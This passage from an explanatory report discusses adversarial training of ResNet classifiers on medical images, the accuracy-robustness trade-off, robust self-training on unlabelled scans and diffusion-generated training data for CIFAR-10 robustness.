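
Adversarial training removed the simple pattern. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD:

| Images | Test limit | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
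|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 10 | 94.0 / 82.1 | 88.3 / 74.1 | 84.9 / 73.0 | 89.9 / 61.1 |
| Skin | 1 | 88.1 / 82.4 | 89.6 / 74.5 | 88.0 / 80.0 | 89.6 / 74.9 |
| Retina | 4 | 78.1 / 47.3 | 71.0 / 62.6 | 62.8 / 57.1 | 88.7 / 68.0 |

On chest X-rays, the smallest ResNet lost the least from both the defense and the attack. Its score on clean images fell by 3.4 points and the attack lowered it by another 11.9, compared with 7.0 and 28.8 for ResNet-50. On retinal scans, the largest ResNet lost the least from both. This task has four classes instead of two, and its training limit was the largest of the three, so it may have needed a bigger network. Mądry and colleagues also found that small networks sometimes fail to learn under PGD training.

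Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the defended network with the highest clean accuracy will likely be the most robust. In their retinal results, the network with the highest clean accuracy was also the most accurate under attack, but ResNet-8 had the second-highest clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy under attack.

Several details limit what can be made of these figures:

- The five-layer network, the most robust before the defence, is missing from the adversarial training results.
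- The clean accuracies of the four undefended ResNets are the same to two decimals for skin and retina (95.53%, 95.03%, 95.07% and 95.20%). One set is probably a copying error, so the clean cost is uncertain for both.
- According to the methods section of *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, the attacks aimed at the class the network considered least likely. With four retinal classes this is harder than aiming at the nearest wrong one, so the retinal scores are probably too high.
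- The training limits were 3/255 for chest, 1/255 for skin and 10/255 for retina, which don't match the test limits except on skin.

Network size clearly matters, then, but a hospital would have to find the right size for each task by testing.

### Is the trade-off inevitable?

In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) shows that such a classifier must exist if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is then right on every clean input and stays right under every perturbation smaller than $r$. The two results are consistent because the bell curves in Tsipras and colleagues' example overlap, so no such distance separates the classes.

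Medical images may or may not be separated enough for the theorem to apply. X-rays of two different patients differ in thousands of pixels by far more than a few brightness steps, which suggests that they are separated. But labels near the border between two grades of disease depend on who did the grading, and no classifier can be right about two nearly identical scans with different labels. The theorem also guarantees only that a good classifier exists, and a hospital still has to find it using a limited number of scans.

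Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that the trade-off arises in this search. They point out that people are both accurate and insensitive to tiny perturbations, so a classifier with both properties must be possible. This argument is convincing for everyday photographs, but less so for a clinical task on which a network beats doctors, because the network may do better by using patterns that no doctor sees. Tsipras and colleagues make much the same point about benchmarks on which networks outscore people.

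Raghunathan and colleagues show how correct extra training data can make a model worse. Suppose that the right prediction is simply the value of $x_1$, and that a second input, $x_2$, is irrelevant. A linear model has seen no data about either, and its fitting method picks the smallest weights that match the data, so both weights are 0. Now add one correct example, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and the answer 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. The weight on $x_1$ has improved, but the model has also started to use $x_2$. If $x_2$ varies a lot among new patients, with a variance of 10 against 1 for $x_1$, the average squared error changes as follows:

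$$\text{before: } 1^2\cdot 1 + 0^2\cdot 10 = 1, \qquad \text{after: } 0.5^2\cdot 1 + 0.5^2\cdot 10 = 2.75.$$

Training on an adversarial example can do harm even when its label is correct, because the model may fit the example in a way that distorts its predictions on other inputs. With enough varied examples, only the right weights would fit them all, and the harm would disappear. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as they added labelled images.

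Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training began to reduce accuracy on clean inputs as the training set grew. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models in some settings. These results may be compatible with the earlier ones if the loss first appears and then shrinks as data is added, but no study described here measures it across the full range of dataset sizes on medical images.

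Training on unlabelled scans may be the most practical way to narrow the gap. In robust self-training, an ordinary model first labels a large pool of unlabelled images, and a second model then trains adversarially on both these and the originally labelled images. The second model learns to resist perturbations while staying close to the first model's predictions on ordinary images. Raghunathan and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 this method improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images over plain adversarial training at every training-set size, and helped most when there were few labelled images.

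*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explains why labels matter so little here. A robust model's output must stay the same when the input changes slightly, and a researcher can check this without knowing the right answer. The second term of TRADES doesn't use the label either. Hospitals are well placed to try training on unlabelled data because they usually have many more stored scans than labelled ones. One risk is that the first model's mistakes become training labels for the second.

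### What scale achieves on general benchmarks

Researchers outside medicine have made the most progress by generating extra training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports tests with up to 50 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, alongside the 50,000 real ones. An established training method of this kind scored 92.44% on clean images and 67.31% under AutoAttack. When the network also learned from the diffusion model's internal representations, the scores rose to 93.17% and 67.86%. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues' network scored about 87% on clean images and 47% under a weaker attack.

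Defended models have therefore recovered most of the clean accuracy they used to lose. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary wide network had a clean accuracy of 95.29%, only 2 points above the best defended model. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) lists a large pre-trained transformer with a clean accuracy of 97.88%, which AutoAttack cut to zero. The best defended model's clean accuracy is still within 5 points of the transformer's.

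AutoAttack still lowers the best defended network's score by 25 points, and the recovered share is about 70%. That is close to the 65% and 71% that Mouton and colleagues reached on pathology and retinal images, although they allowed perturbations only half as large as the 8/255 usually used on CIFAR-10.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the amount of training data is decisive. But even unlimited data may not close the gap. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier work found that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rises with the size of the network and the dataset but levels off near 90%. Part of the reason is that some attacks change the picture enough to fool people too, so the original label is no longer clearly right.

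The same source notes that poor synthetic images limit the benefit of adding more. This could be a serious obstacle in medicine, because a generator needs many real scans and its training data will contain the fewest examples of rare diseases, which are the examples a small hospital dataset most needs. None of the clinical studies described earlier trained on nearly as many synthetic images, so it is unknown how much of the CIFAR-10 improvement would carry over to scans.
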